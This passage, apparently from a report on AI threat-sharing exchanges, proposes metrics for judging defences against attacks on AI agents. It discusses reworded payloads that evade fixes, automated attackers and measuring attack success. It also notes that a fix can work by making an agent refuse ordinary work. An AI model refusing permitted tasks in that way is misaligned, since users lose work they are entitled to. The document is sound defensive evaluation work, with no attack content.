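| Time to protection | Hours from the first sighting by any member until a receiver's defence is running | No |
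| Share of reports new to the receiver | Reports about attacks the receiver didn't know of, divided by all the reports it received | No |
| Precision | Real attacks divided by all flagged items | No |
| Attack success before and after | Successful runs divided by all runs, before and after the receiver acts | Not for testing one fix, but yes for judging the exchange as a whole |

#### Speed, novelty and precision

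The exchange should measure each stage of the time to protection separately, because each delay has a different remedy. More analysts may shorten a three-day wait to confirm a report, but they won't help if members then take three weeks to install a rule. An average would leave out members that never install the defence, so the exchange should also publish the share of affected members that had it running within a set period, such as seven days.

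A receiver should check its records as soon as a report arrives to see whether the information is new, before it forgets what it already knew. It also needs to count how many of the new reports are relevant to its agent. Most entries in conventional threat feeds were new to any given receiver, so novelty alone isn't a sign of quality.

A person can estimate the rules' precision by checking a random sample of the items they flag. Members could raise this figure by reporting only obvious attacks, so the exchange should also plant harmless test attacks and publish the share that the rules catch.

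#### Attack success

A developer can test a single fix without a control group by running the same attack on the old and new versions of its agent. But a fix can stop the original payload and fail against a slightly different one, as happened with many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. The developer should therefore also try reworded versions that it didn't use while making the fix, and let an automated attacker make a set number of attempts. Kurakin and colleagues' measure, the share of scenarios that resist 150 attempts, would work well for the automated test. The developer should also report how many ordinary tasks the new version completes, since a fix can stop attacks by making the agent refuse ordinary work.

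Judging the exchange as a whole is harder because members' models would improve without it. Suppose that, in the year after a group of developers joins, the success rate of a standard set of attacks on their agents falls from 30 to 12 per cent. Among similar developers outside the exchange, it falls from 30 to 20 per cent. The exchange can then claim credit for at most 8 of the 18 percentage points:

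(30 − 12) − (30 − 20) = 8

Even that may be too much, since companies that join an exchange probably care more about security than those that don't. If an exchange can't admit every applicant at once, it could make a fairer comparison by admitting equally qualified ones in random order and comparing the early members with those still waiting. The Open Secure AI Alliance has had hundreds of applicants waiting for approval, so SAFE might be able to do this when it opens. It should still send urgent warnings to everyone on the waiting list.

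#### What exchanges publish

No exchange for AI threats is known to publish any of these four measures. The red-team competitions provide some outside evidence, and Dziemian and colleagues plan to update theirs every quarter. Rerunning some old attacks each time could show whether models are becoming more resistant, though not whether sharing is the reason.

An exchange could start by publishing quarterly figures, combined across members, for time to protection, new reports and precision. These wouldn't identify any member or reveal a working attack. Members may be more reluctant to publish attack success rates, because customers would use them to compare products. The exchange could publish only the average rate across members and give each company its own rate privately.
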